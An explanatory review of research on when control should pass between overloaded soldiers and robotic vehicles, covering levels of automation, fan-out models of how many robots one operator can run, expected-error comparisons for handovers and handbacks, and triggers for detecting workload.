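# Shifting control between soldiers and robotic systems when soldiers are overloaded

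## Soldiers, robots and the problem of too much to do

Armies now give individual soldiers several uncrewed vehicles to look after, usually on top of their existing work. One person can manage most of the time, but sometimes too many things need attention at once. Part of the work then has to be left undone or handed to someone else or to the machine. Research on shifting control is about when a machine should take over part of a soldier's work, when the soldier should take it back, and who is responsible for what happens in between.

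A sergeant riding in a convoy might have a reconnaissance drone flying ahead and two uncrewed ground vehicles on the road behind it. She is also supposed to watch the ground around her own vehicle, and the company commander is on the radio asking for her position. While she is reading out a grid reference, the drone's camera picks up a patch of road that may have been dug up overnight, and one of the ground vehicles stops at a ditch and waits for instructions.

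The scene closely resembles simulated convoys described in *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory. In these simulations, one person supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats in every direction. Software suggested new routes when something unexpected happened.

The sergeant's drone and ground vehicles are robotic autonomous systems ("robots" for short), which are uncrewed ground, air or sea vehicles, or groups of them, that carry out some tasks without continuous human steering. She is their operator, the soldier who directs or supervises one or more robots. Barnes and colleagues point out that the dictionary sense of "autonomous", free of outside control, is misleading for military use because every combat system stays under ultimate human control. They compare the software to a soldier who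 has some freedom to act within a commander's orders.

### Workload, overload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up. Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more attention than the person has, so that some are delayed, dropped or done badly. The sergeant's workload was high before the ditch, and it became overload when the vehicle sat waiting and nobody looked at the road.

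This definition identifies overload by what happens to the tasks. People can report strain, but it is a poor measure of overload. A soldier can feel stretched to the limit and still catch everything, or feel fine because she is attending only to the radio and doesn't know that the drone has found something. Because people don't feel themselves missing an event, late answers, unseen warnings and idle robots are better signs of overload than a feeling of strain alone.

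Specialists in robot interfaces were worrying about such errors by November 2004, when they met at a workshop in the United States. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the National Research Council's summary of the workshop, lists two ways attention goes wrong, which are staying too long on one task and jumping to something new and compelling that turns out not to matter. David Dahn, whose company was developing control units for the Army, added that just switching between systems can easily overload someone. These claims were based on expert judgement, not counts of errors.

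Overload comes in bursts partly because several robots can need help at once. At the same workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory described trials in which experimental ground vehicles ran on their own about 88 percent of the time, with human interventions of one to three minutes. Today's vehicles presumably do better, but if the figure still held, four of them would take up 48 percent of an operator's time, provided they never needed help simultaneously. If each got stuck independently of the others, two or more would need help at once about 7 percent of the time, or roughly four minutes in every hour. They probably don't get stuck independently, since fog, broken ground or an ambush affects all four together. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep usefully busy, therefore depends on peak workload as well as average workload.

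Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, proposed this three-part definition. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) give the example of a driver who sees that a parked car has its wheels turned, understands that it might pull out, and expects to have to brake. Similarly, the sergeant would see disturbed earth, understand that it might hide a mine, and expect a vehicle to reach it in two minutes.

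Taking work off people sometimes leaves them more attention for everything else. De Winter and colleagues cite driving studies in which automation improved awareness, apparently because drivers had a reason to keep watching the road. But people who supervise a machine may also look at less of what is going on, and then they struggle when they have to take over a task it has been doing for them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Relieving an overloaded soldier may therefore make it harder for that soldier to take control back later.

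### Which part of a task, and how much of it

Giving a machine control can mean many things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the convoy, the drone's camera sweeps the road (acquiring), software marks the patch of earth as suspicious (analysing), a person or a machine picks a detour (deciding), and the vehicles drive it (acting). A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The three researchers wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing, because they believed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

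Some stages look safer to hand over than others. Barnes and colleagues regard filtering information as a good candidate for automation, whereas choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight. They would also let software handle housekeeping, such as keeping the distance between vehicles in a convoy, and jobs that leave no time to ask, such as avoiding a collision. The division seems sensible, though filtering is riskier than it looks. If the software leaves the disturbed earth off the sergeant's screen, she still formally chooses the route, but without the most important information.

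The usual scale for "how much" comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Applied to rerouting one of the sergeant's vehicles, and following the version that later writers made standard, the levels run roughly like this:

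1. The sergeant works out the route with no help.
2. The computer shows her all the available routes.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer recommends one, and the vehicle takes it if she approves.
6. The computer gives her a limited time to veto the route, after which the vehicle goes.
7. The vehicle goes, and the computer then informs her.
8. The vehicle goes, and the computer informs her only if she asks.
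9. The vehicle goes, and the computer informs her only if its program rates the news as worth sending.
10. The vehicle goes, and nothing she does has any effect.

At level 5 the sergeant is "in the loop", meaning that the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6 she is "on the loop", meaning that the machine acts unless a person stops it. Although the levels are adjacent, an overloaded soldier's silence has opposite effects at each. If she is busy on the radio and doesn't answer, the level 5 vehicle stays stuck at the ditch, while the level 6 vehicle drives off without anyone having checked its decision.

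The scale has its critics. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A single line from "all human" to "all machine" also suggests that any control the machine gains is lost to the person, which isn't always true. A vehicle that keeps its own distance, for example, may leave the sergeant with more say over where the convoy goes. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, make the more damaging criticism. They agree with a colleague, Kaber, that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what people observe in real life. The levels are therefore useful for stating exactly what passed to the machine, but much less reliable for predicting how the soldier will cope afterwards.

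### Sharing, trading and choosing the moment

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it, a distinction that later writers often blur. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. De Winter and colleagues give examples from cars. A steering wheel that nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane shares the steering. Cruise control that keeps the distance to the car in front is an example of trading, because it has taken over that task and the driver only watches.

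Their article is a debate that ends with both sides agreeing that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading it works better in simple ones. This is a reasoned position about driving on roads, and they note that only a few studies have compared the two directly. A soldier with several robots has less choice, because sharing control means helping to steer continuously, and the sergeant can't do that for every vehicle at once. Most of what follows is therefore about trading.

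A trade can pass a task from the soldier to the machine, which is a handover, or from the machine to the soldier, which is a handback. Handbacks are awkward because a mismatch can develop while the machine is in control. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encountered this in the late 1970s while developing SUPERMAN, a manipulator in which a mechanical arm copied the movements of a second arm in the operator's hands. After the computer had been running the working arm for a while, the two arms were in different positions, and the system needed a special takeover state to clear the mismatch before the operator could carry on. A soldier who takes back a ground vehicle faces a similar mismatch between the vehicle's situation and her picture of it.

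Designers can fix the division of work in advance or let it change during the mission. Traditionally, they fixed it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that each task went entirely to either the human or the machine, and that interest in intermediate levels came later, as a way of keeping the operator involved. These intermediate levels can also be fixed in advance. A division that can change needs a trigger, the event or measurement that causes control to shift, which might be reaching a point on the map, an incoming missile or a reading from the soldier's body.

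In adaptive automation the system decides when tasks move between human and machine, while in adaptable automation the human decides. Barnes and colleagues describe adaptive systems that monitor the surroundings or the operator's mental state and take over functions during overload. They also describe adaptable systems in which the operator calls ready-made routines, or "plays", during the mission, much as a team captain would.

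Each has a weakness. Calling a play is a task, and the sergeant has the least attention to spare for it when she most needs help. An adaptive system spares her the decision but can leave her unsure whether she or the machine is in control. De Winter and colleagues report that people make mode errors more often when the machine can change its own setting. A mode error is an action that fits one setting while the machine is in another. One compromise is for the operator to agree before the mission on who has precedence in which circumstances. Barnes and colleagues cite the example of missile defence, where the operator can overrule the automation until a critical time limit, after which the defences fire automatically.

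Shifting control of a task to a machine does not shift responsibility for the result. If the sergeant's vehicle has been driving itself for ten minutes and hits a farmer's car, no commander or court can hold the vehicle to account. Barnes and colleagues state the doctrine that military decisions are human responsibilities and that operators must understand the consequences of supervising such systems. Adaptive automation makes that doctrine harder to apply, because it can take control from the sergeant without her choosing it. Whether she or the people who set the trigger must then answer for the result depends partly on how the law defines human control.

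### Why the question is pressing now

Planners want fewer people per vehicle. The Army Research Laboratory slides *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory* (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023) give a ratio of four soldiers per system for the Abrams tank and less than one per system for the next generation of combat vehicles, counting drones and software agents as systems too. The platoon in the slides shrinks only from 16 soldiers to between 12 and 14, so most of the fall in the ratio comes from adding systems, and the remaining soldiers have more to supervise.

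The Pentagon is also beginning to use ground robots more widely, as Ukraine has, although many of the American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles, a job that leaves troops badly exposed (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). By then, the US Army had begun to learn that units can handle only so many uncrewed systems (Seck, 2025, *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*).

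Pilots face the same problem at higher speed. The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters. In October, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) described a test in which an F-22 pilot gave one of these drones high-level instructions from the cockpit and left the flying to the drone. The Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). It is unclear how many one person will manage, but past proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter.

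Trevithick was reporting on a panel at I/ITSEC, a military simulation and training conference, on 1 December 2026. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, spoke there of "a massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators", referring to operators in general. He also thought that pilots with drone wingmen risked having more data than they could handle once all the sensors were connected. To prevent this, he wants a pilot's decisions in battle to be about as intuitive as using a phone, which is very complex inside but which anyone can use.

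Cropsey offered no measurements, but he is a senior official in the office that buys these aircraft and has little obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in his own programme. Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, a report by officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, had argued similarly that equipment for small ground units overloads its users and wastes money if it is designed without regard for the limits of human attention. Better displays would surely help by making each decision quicker, but a pilot or sergeant with three decisions due in the same five seconds may still have to let the machine make one.

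### The central difficulty

Suppose the sergeant's convoy comes under fire. Smoke covers the road, a burning truck blocks it, jamming breaks up the drone's video, and people are running in several directions. She now has far more to do than she can manage, which is the usual reason for a handover. But the robots' software was trained on other situations, perhaps clear tracks and moving traffic. Researchers call this difference between the conditions in training and those in use a distribution shift. A vehicle that was not trained on thick smoke might treat it as a wall, or fail to recognise a man lying in the road, and that is the usual reason for a handback. A confusing battlefield can therefore give the soldier reasons to hand over control and to take it back at the same time.

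Two of the works already cited imply opposite advice for the sergeant. Barnes and colleagues describe adaptive systems in which the machine takes over functions during overload or emergencies and returns them in normal operation. De Winter and colleagues describe the human as needed again once conditions exceed the automation's limits. Each rule makes sense on its own, but they conflict in an ambush, which is an emergency that also exceeds those limits.

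An enemy can also cause this deliberately. Lane and Rexwinkle contrast simple settings, where the automation's capabilities are fixed and known to everyone, with military ones, where hostile action may keep changing them. In their best case an attack merely stops decision-making, but in their worst it steers decisions towards a bad outcome, and an overloaded operator is unlikely to notice.

The two problems don't always coincide. The sergeant can be overloaded on a familiar road in good weather because three people want reports from her, and then letting the vehicles drive themselves is probably fine. A vehicle can also encounter snow for the first time when she has nothing else to do and can easily take over. We would need data to know how much of real overload happens when the vehicles are also in unfamiliar conditions, and we shouldn't assume that all of it does. But the two problems are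 likely to coincide when people are shooting, so the overlap matters more than its frequency suggests.

The sergeant has some partial solutions. She could hand the robots only narrow jobs, such as avoiding collisions, and keep choosing the route herself. She could order them to stop, although a stationary vehicle in an ambush is a target. She could pass them to another soldier, who is quite possibly under the same fire. Planning in advance how to divide her attention won't help much either, since, according to Barnes and colleagues, combat is too volatile for that in many situations.

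Choosing among these options takes several kinds of evidence. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate when a handover is worthwhile, if they have figures for how well the soldier and the machine perform. Studies of workload measurement help establish whether a trigger can detect overload early enough to be useful. Simulator experiments show what people do with the attention a handover frees, and how well they manage a handback. Tests of machines in unfamiliar situations show how far performance drops and whether the software warns of the drop. Field exercises add fatigue and bad radio links to the test conditions. Accident reports cover deaths involving real weapons, but only in cases that went wrong. Law and doctrine bear on who is accountable for those cases.

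However, the results of separate experiments can't simply be added together. If an experiment overloads the soldier while the machine works perfectly, handing over control will look wise. Taking control back will look easy in a test that gives the machine situations it handles poorly while a rested engineer stands by. Testing the sergeant's case requires an overloaded soldier and a poorly performing machine in the same trial.

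## Models of when control should pass

Researchers can study much of the problem with models before they test an overloaded soldier and a poorly performing robot together. Some models calculate whether an operator has time to manage all her robots. Others compare the mistakes that the operator and the machine would make.

### How many robots one person can run

The simplest models of time use two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reason that while one robot runs by itself, the operator can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first robot gives the fan-out:

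fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of the sergeant's robots runs well for 100 seconds and then needs her for 20. While the first one runs, she can attend to five others, so her fan-out is six. She has no slack, because the first robot needs her again just as she finishes with the sixth.

Now the robots move onto rough ground and come under fire. They get stuck sooner, so NT falls to 40 seconds, and each problem is harder to understand, so IT rises to 30 seconds. Fan-out drops to 40/30 + 1, or about 2.3, but she still has six robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as the share of a person's attention it takes up. On the easy ground, each robot took 20 seconds out of every 120, and six of them filled 100 percent of her time. Under fire, each takes 30 seconds out of every 70, and six would need about 257 percent of her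 time, so she will leave about three-fifths of the work undone.

These figures are made up, but experiments support the direction of the change. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. People kept about nine of the most intelligent robots moving at once when obstacles filled 22 percent of the maze, and about five when obstacles filled 35 percent. The robots needed new instructions sooner, but each instruction took about the same effort, so the longer interaction time in the sergeant's example is a guess about how gunfire affects people. Making a less intelligent type of robot five times faster cut its fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, so one person may be able to control fewer vehicles when they have to hurry through an ambush.

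Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens neglect time. A planner can therefore make one soldier look capable of running more robots just by tolerating worse driving.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the operator only looks after robots. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) notes that a soldier on foot who controls robots will probably have to keep fighting as a member of the platoon. Operators also can't work at full capacity all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

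Both points reduce the number of robots the sergeant can run. If she can be busy 70 percent of the time, and using the radio and watching the ground around her take up 30 percent, she has 40 percent left for robots. She can then run 2.4 robots on easy ground but only 0.9 under fire, where even one is slightly too many. The standard formula can't give a result below one because of its "+ 1".

Cummings and Mitchell's own objection concerns waiting. A robot that needs help doesn't get it at once, so they add a waiting time (WT):

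fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A robot waits either because the operator is dealing with another robot or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Adding 20 seconds of waiting to the easy-ground example cuts the sergeant's fan-out from six to 3.5.

To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, and waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. Slow noticing was the largest source of delay, making up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Including waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that helped the operator. The smallest drop, 36 percent, came with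 the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

This finding matters for handovers because software that speeds up each decision reduces interaction time and queues but doesn't help a robot whose operator has forgotten it. More help doesn't always reduce overload either. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Of the four versions tested, people performed worst with this one, because they tried to perfect the whole schedule and lost track of what was happening at the time. The version with the veto did best on several measures,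 but its drones destroyed more friendly targets.

Real teams also mix different robots, so they have no single NT or IT. For these teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run unattended for long enough while the operator serves the others. For example, a drone might run for ten minutes and then need a minute of attention, while two ground vehicles each run for 40 seconds and then need ten seconds. Together they take up only 49 percent of the operator's time, but the team fails the test because both ground vehicles run out of neglect time whenever the operator spends a minute on the drone. The test assumes that no robot's performance depends on another's, which is false for vehicles sharing one narrow road.

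A more basic objection is that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with what the person is willing to let it do. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, and the results were far too high. In actual use, people saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with long ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the robot's ability as only an upper limit. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate, and that people fall further below the limit as their estimate of the robots departs from what the robots can do. In his dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) adds that commanding robots in groups allows larger teams, but the person sees less of each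 robot and has less control over it.

By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out predicts, once the model allows for varying times and different ways of scheduling the operator. This result comes from mathematics and simulation, whereas Perkins and colleagues measured people. Both could be right, because a perfectly scheduled operator might manage more robots than fan-out predicts even if real operators manage fewer.

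### Telling the operator where to look

Software could tell the operator which robot to attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tried this in a simulated building search. The operator had eight minutes to fetch as many of 22 objects as possible, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

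In a first study, 16 people scored best with four to six robots. With eight, they lost more robots. They could have left two parked, but only three people did.

The researchers then built a model from their observations of how a robot's state changes while someone attends to it, how it changes while nobody does, how long people take to choose the next robot, and which one they choose. A computer could use the model to replay the mission with a different rule for choosing and estimate the score. The best rule it found raised the estimated score by nearly three points per mission with eight robots.

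The gain didn't appear in a test with 12 new people. They chose robots themselves in one session, saw the software's recommendations in another, and had to take the software's choice in a third. Scores were lowest when the software chose, although the differences were small enough to be chance. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot the software had picked, partly because they had to work out what was going on with it. The forecast was also wrong because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one visual task from 20 seconds to 15.

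The model predicted the results well once the researchers entered the correct times. They concluded that operators should treat such models as guidance rather than as rules, which seems right. The extra 1.6 seconds looks like a small case of the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Comparing expected errors

All of these models are based on time, but a soldier who has run out of time may still do a task better than the machine would, so deciding who should act also requires error rates. An obvious rule is to give the task to whichever is less likely to get it wrong, including any errors caused by the transfer.

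The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. A soldier errs 2 percent of the time at normal workload and 15 percent when overloaded. A machine errs 5 percent of the time in familiar situations and 40 percent in unfamiliar ones. An abrupt handback adds 30 percentage points to the soldier's error rate, because she has to act before she understands what is happening. For simplicity, the soldier's error rate is the same in familiar and unfamiliar situations, which understates her errors in unfamiliar ones.

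| Situation | Soldier already in control | Soldier after an abrupt handback | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, normal workload | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Familiar, overloaded | 15% | 45% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar, normal workload | 2% | 32% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar, overloaded | 15% | 45% | 40% |

If the sergeant is overloaded on a familiar road, the vehicle should drive itself, because 5 percent is better than 15 percent. If smoke covers the road while she is steering, she should keep control despite being overloaded, because 15 percent is better than 40 percent.

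But suppose the vehicle was already driving itself when the smoke appeared. If it abruptly handed control back to an overloaded sergeant, her error rate would be 45 percent, slightly worse than the machine's 40 percent. The right choice therefore depends on who already has control, as well as on the workload and the road. Even a sergeant with time to spare on a familiar road shouldn't take over from a machine that is driving well until she has caught up with what it is doing.

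In practice nobody knows for certain whether a situation is familiar to the machine. If the chance that it is unfamiliar is q, the machine's expected error rate is 5 + 35q percent. An overloaded soldier's error rate is 15 percent, so handing control to the machine lowers the expected error rate only if q is below 10/35, or about 29 percent.

Whether a trigger that detects only overload reduces errors depends on how often overloaded moments are also unfamiliar to the machine. If 10 percent are, handing over control every time gives an error rate of 8.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for the overloaded soldier alone. If combat raises the overlap to 60 percent, the error rate rises to 26 percent, and the soldier would do better without help.

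### When neither should act

The table shows no good option for an overloaded soldier in an unfamiliar situation. The best figure is 15 percent if she already has control and 40 percent if the machine has it. Stopping may be better than letting either the soldier or the machine continue.

Whether halting is better depends on how much harm it does. If a halt does a tenth as much harm as an error, the vehicle should halt whenever the lowest available error rate is above 10 percent, which includes both of these cases. Under fire, a halt might do half as much harm as an error, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. Whichever of the two was already driving, the sergeant or the machine, should then continue. If it was the machine, it would be driving in conditions it was never trained for, only because the alternatives are worse.

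Relieving the sergeant of other work is often better than taking over the task she is struggling with. If she stops answering the radio, or software sends her position reports for her, she may return to normal workload and a 2 percent error rate on the route. The machine should therefore take the tasks that are still routine for it, even if the unfamiliar one overloaded her.

She could also pass the vehicle to another soldier. If he has been following its progress, his error rate might be close to 2 percent. If he hasn't, it is 32 percent, the same as in an abrupt handback and about twice the overloaded sergeant's rate. A spare operator is therefore useful only if he has enough free attention to follow the vehicle before he takes over. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a set of robots and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below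 their maximum capacity. That is a reason not to give every soldier in a platoon as many robots as fan-out allows.

The rule also needs a margin so that control doesn't switch back and forth with every small change in the figures. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three studies, each with 40 people, in which some extra workload remained after a task moved between manual and automatic control. Frequent switches meant to relieve a soldier could therefore keep her overloaded.

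### Warning the human or acting for her

The published work closest to this rule concerns cars. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) ask when a machine may take authority from a human without being told to. In their main example, the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

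A warning prevents the accident only if three things go right. The computer must recognise the danger, it must recognise that the driver isn't braking, and the driver must respond:

P(warning works) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking removes the last factor, the driver's response, so it prevents the accident at least as often as a warning does. With invented values of 95, 98 and 80 percent for the three factors, the warning works 74 percent of the time and the braking 93 percent. An overloaded soldier is presumably less likely to respond than an attentive driver, which strengthens the case for letting the machine act.

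The drawback is false alarms. The computer is equally likely to misread a safe road whether it warns or brakes, but a needless warning is only annoying, whereas needless braking may cause a crash from behind. The formulas also describe each state of the road separately and leave out how often it occurs, which matters a lot. If the driver misses a real danger in one moment out of a thousand, and the computer misreads 1 percent of safe moments, the car would brake needlessly about ten times for every time it braked correctly. A trigger that takes control from soldiers would have the same problem, since real emergencies are rare even in war.

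Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel so that she has to push harder, or ignore her steering. Ignoring it prevents the most accidents. In simulator experiments that they describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. However, they did not fully accept a car that overruled their steering, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but may resist if it stops them from doing something they want to do.

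This suggests that a vehicle may move out of danger when the sergeant hasn't answered, but shouldn't refuse an order she has given. The stiff steering wheel is a useful compromise because it makes her confirm a doubtful order without blocking it.

The argument for machine action is weaker on a battlefield than on a motorway, though. Once a car has recognised the danger, the correct response is obvious, and Inagaki and Sheridan reasonably assume that the brakes will work. A vehicle in an ambush must also choose among several responses, any of which may be wrong, and smoke can make it harder both to recognise the danger and to choose the right response.

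### A model that takes authority from the machine

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model in which a machine loses authority when the human is overloaded, whereas adaptive automation would normally give it more. In the paper's example, a person and an AI system in a planning cell spend an hour assessing whether the expected civilian harm from a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city is proportionate to the military advantage. The example involves no robots, but the model's equations for authority and workload could apply to them.

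Each equation in the model gives the rate at which one of six quantities changes. The Greek letters and k's are constants that set the strength of each effect, except σ, the uncertainty of the surroundings, and Δ_obs, a gap in what the partners observe.

- Human expertise: dH/dt = α₁F_HA − β₁C. Feedback from the AI raises the person's expertise, and cognitive load C holds it back.
- AI competence: dA/dt = α₂F_AH − β₂σ. Feedback from the person improves the AI, while uncertainty erodes what it has learned. This is the model's version of distribution shift.
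- Shared situation awareness: dS/dt = γ₁F_sync − γ₂Δ_obs. Updates between the two partners bring their pictures of the situation together, and the gap in observation pulls them apart.
- Trust: dT/dt = δ₁PG − δ₂EQ. Trust rises when the AI performs well compared with the human. The other term is supposed to discourage reliance on badly explained advice.
- Machine authority: dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ. Trust and shared awareness raise the AI's authority, and uncertainty lowers it.
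- Cognitive load: dC/dt = θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U). The rate of incoming tasks, TR, adds load. The expression 1 − U is the fraction of the work that the person still does by hand.

Maathuis and Cools also describe feedback loops that connect these quantities. In one, load above a safety threshold reduces the machine's authority and slows the flow of tasks. This makes sense because an overloaded person can't check what the machine is doing, and an unchecked machine shouldn't help decide how many civilians a strike may harm. A planning cell can also postpone its decision.

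The sergeant can't slow events down. If she loses the machine's help on a familiar road because she is overloaded, her error rate is 15 percent in the invented figures above, compared with 5 percent for the machine. Reducing the machine's authority when a soldier is overloaded makes sense only if the work can wait or the machine is likely to be wrong.

However, the printed equations don't quite match the description. The load equation subtracts the manual work, 1 − U, so load falls fastest when the AI has no authority and doesn't fall at all when the AI has full authority. Giving work to the machine would therefore make the person busier, although Maathuis and Cools describe this term as the relief that autonomy brings. Changing the minus sign to a plus would fix this. They mention elsewhere that a more powerful machine needs more supervision, which could justify the minus sign, but they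 don't explain the term that way.

The trust equation may have a similar fault. If EQ means explanation quality, which is 0.75 in the paper's example, then better explanations reduce trust. The authority equation contains no C, so it omits the loop in which overload reduces authority.

The starting values cause another problem. Trust begins at 0.40 and shared awareness at 0.25, with k₁ = 0.45, k₂ = 0.35 and k₃ = 0.25. Trust and awareness together push authority up by 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 0.2675. Uncertainty would have to exceed 0.2675/0.25, or about 1.07, to outweigh that alone. In the example it is 0.35, which is described as elevated. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, even total uncertainty would not reduce the machine's authority at the start. For an uncertainty of 0.35 to reduce it, k₃ would have to be about 0.76, three times the chosen value.

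In the simulation, the AI's authority rises for much of the first half-hour and collapses only after trust in the AI has fallen. The plan meets the test of proportionality for just 44 percent of the hour, so the team has to delay, abandon or revise it. In the equations as printed, uncertainty reduces the AI's authority mostly through a slow sequence, lowering first its competence and then trust in it. That delay might be tolerable in an hour of planning, but when a vehicle enters smoke, uncertainty needs to reduce the AI's authority within seconds.

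Maathuis and Cools regard the simulation as effective because it reproduces the behaviour one would expect from doctrine. This is weak support, since they built that behaviour into the model and chose the constants themselves. The model is more useful as a list of what a real system would have to measure.

### Answers that depend on assumed inputs

The expected-error rule has the same weakness, because changing a single invented figure can reverse its advice. If the machine errs 20 percent of the time in unfamiliar situations instead of 40, handing it control during overload reduces expected errors until two-thirds of overloaded moments are unfamiliar, rather than 29 percent. If an abrupt handback adds 10 percentage points to the sergeant's error rate instead of 30, she should take the vehicle back in the smoke even when overloaded, because her error rate would be 25 percent, compared with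 the machine's 40.

Experiments on handbacks and tests of machines can replace some of these invented figures with measured ones. But testers can include only the situations they think of, and an enemy will look for others. Nobody can measure in a laboratory how the harm of stopping compares with the harm of an error, so a commander has to decide how many minutes of delay, or how much risk to her own soldiers, she would accept to avoid hitting a farmer's car.

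## Measuring overload and deciding when to act on it

Comparing the soldier's likely errors with the machine's only helps if overload can be detected. In the field, the mechanism that triggers a shift of control has to infer overload from whatever it can observe, before the tasks the soldier has dropped cause harm.

### Five kinds of trigger

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy on fighter cockpits, describes four possible triggers for a handover: critical events, the pilot's workload as judged mostly from performance, signals from the pilot's body, and models of the pilot. A fifth kind of trigger combines these.

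A critical event is something that planners name in advance. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system uses such events. The ship's commander sets a small number of rules, and when an aircraft comes within a given range, the system can prepare a missile for the operator to fire or, at another setting, fire it without the operator. The commander can think the rules through before combat, and nobody has to wear a sensor. However, the rules take effect whether or not the operator is busy. If the sergeant's vehicles took over their own driving whenever someone opened fire, she would get help in an ambush but not on a quiet road when three people wanted reports from her.

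Performance is a more direct measure, since overload consists of late answers and missed warnings. The most reliable measures in the 1992 report track how well a pilot does a small extra task. But a trigger based on performance reacts only after performance has dropped, and people who supervise machines press so few buttons that there may be little to measure. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also points out that poor performance can come from having too much to do or too little, which call for opposite remedies.

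Bodily signals can be measured continuously, even when the operator is sitting still and thinking. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on a "biocybernetic" link between pilot and aircraft in the 1970s. It returned to the idea in the early 2000s with a programme called Augmented Cognition, which tried to adapt computers to the user's measured mental state. But the signals are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 95 percent is good on almost any task, whereas a brain response of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without knowing how it was recorded. Pilots may also dislike being monitored.

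A model calculates how busy the operator should be from her current tasks, so it needs no sensors. In *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, Rusnock (2013) simulated an operator who watched reports from several uncrewed vehicles, and the simulation predicted workload better than many bodily measures did. But designers can model only the situations they imagine, and Parasuraman and colleagues note that an enemy will do all it can to be unpredictable.

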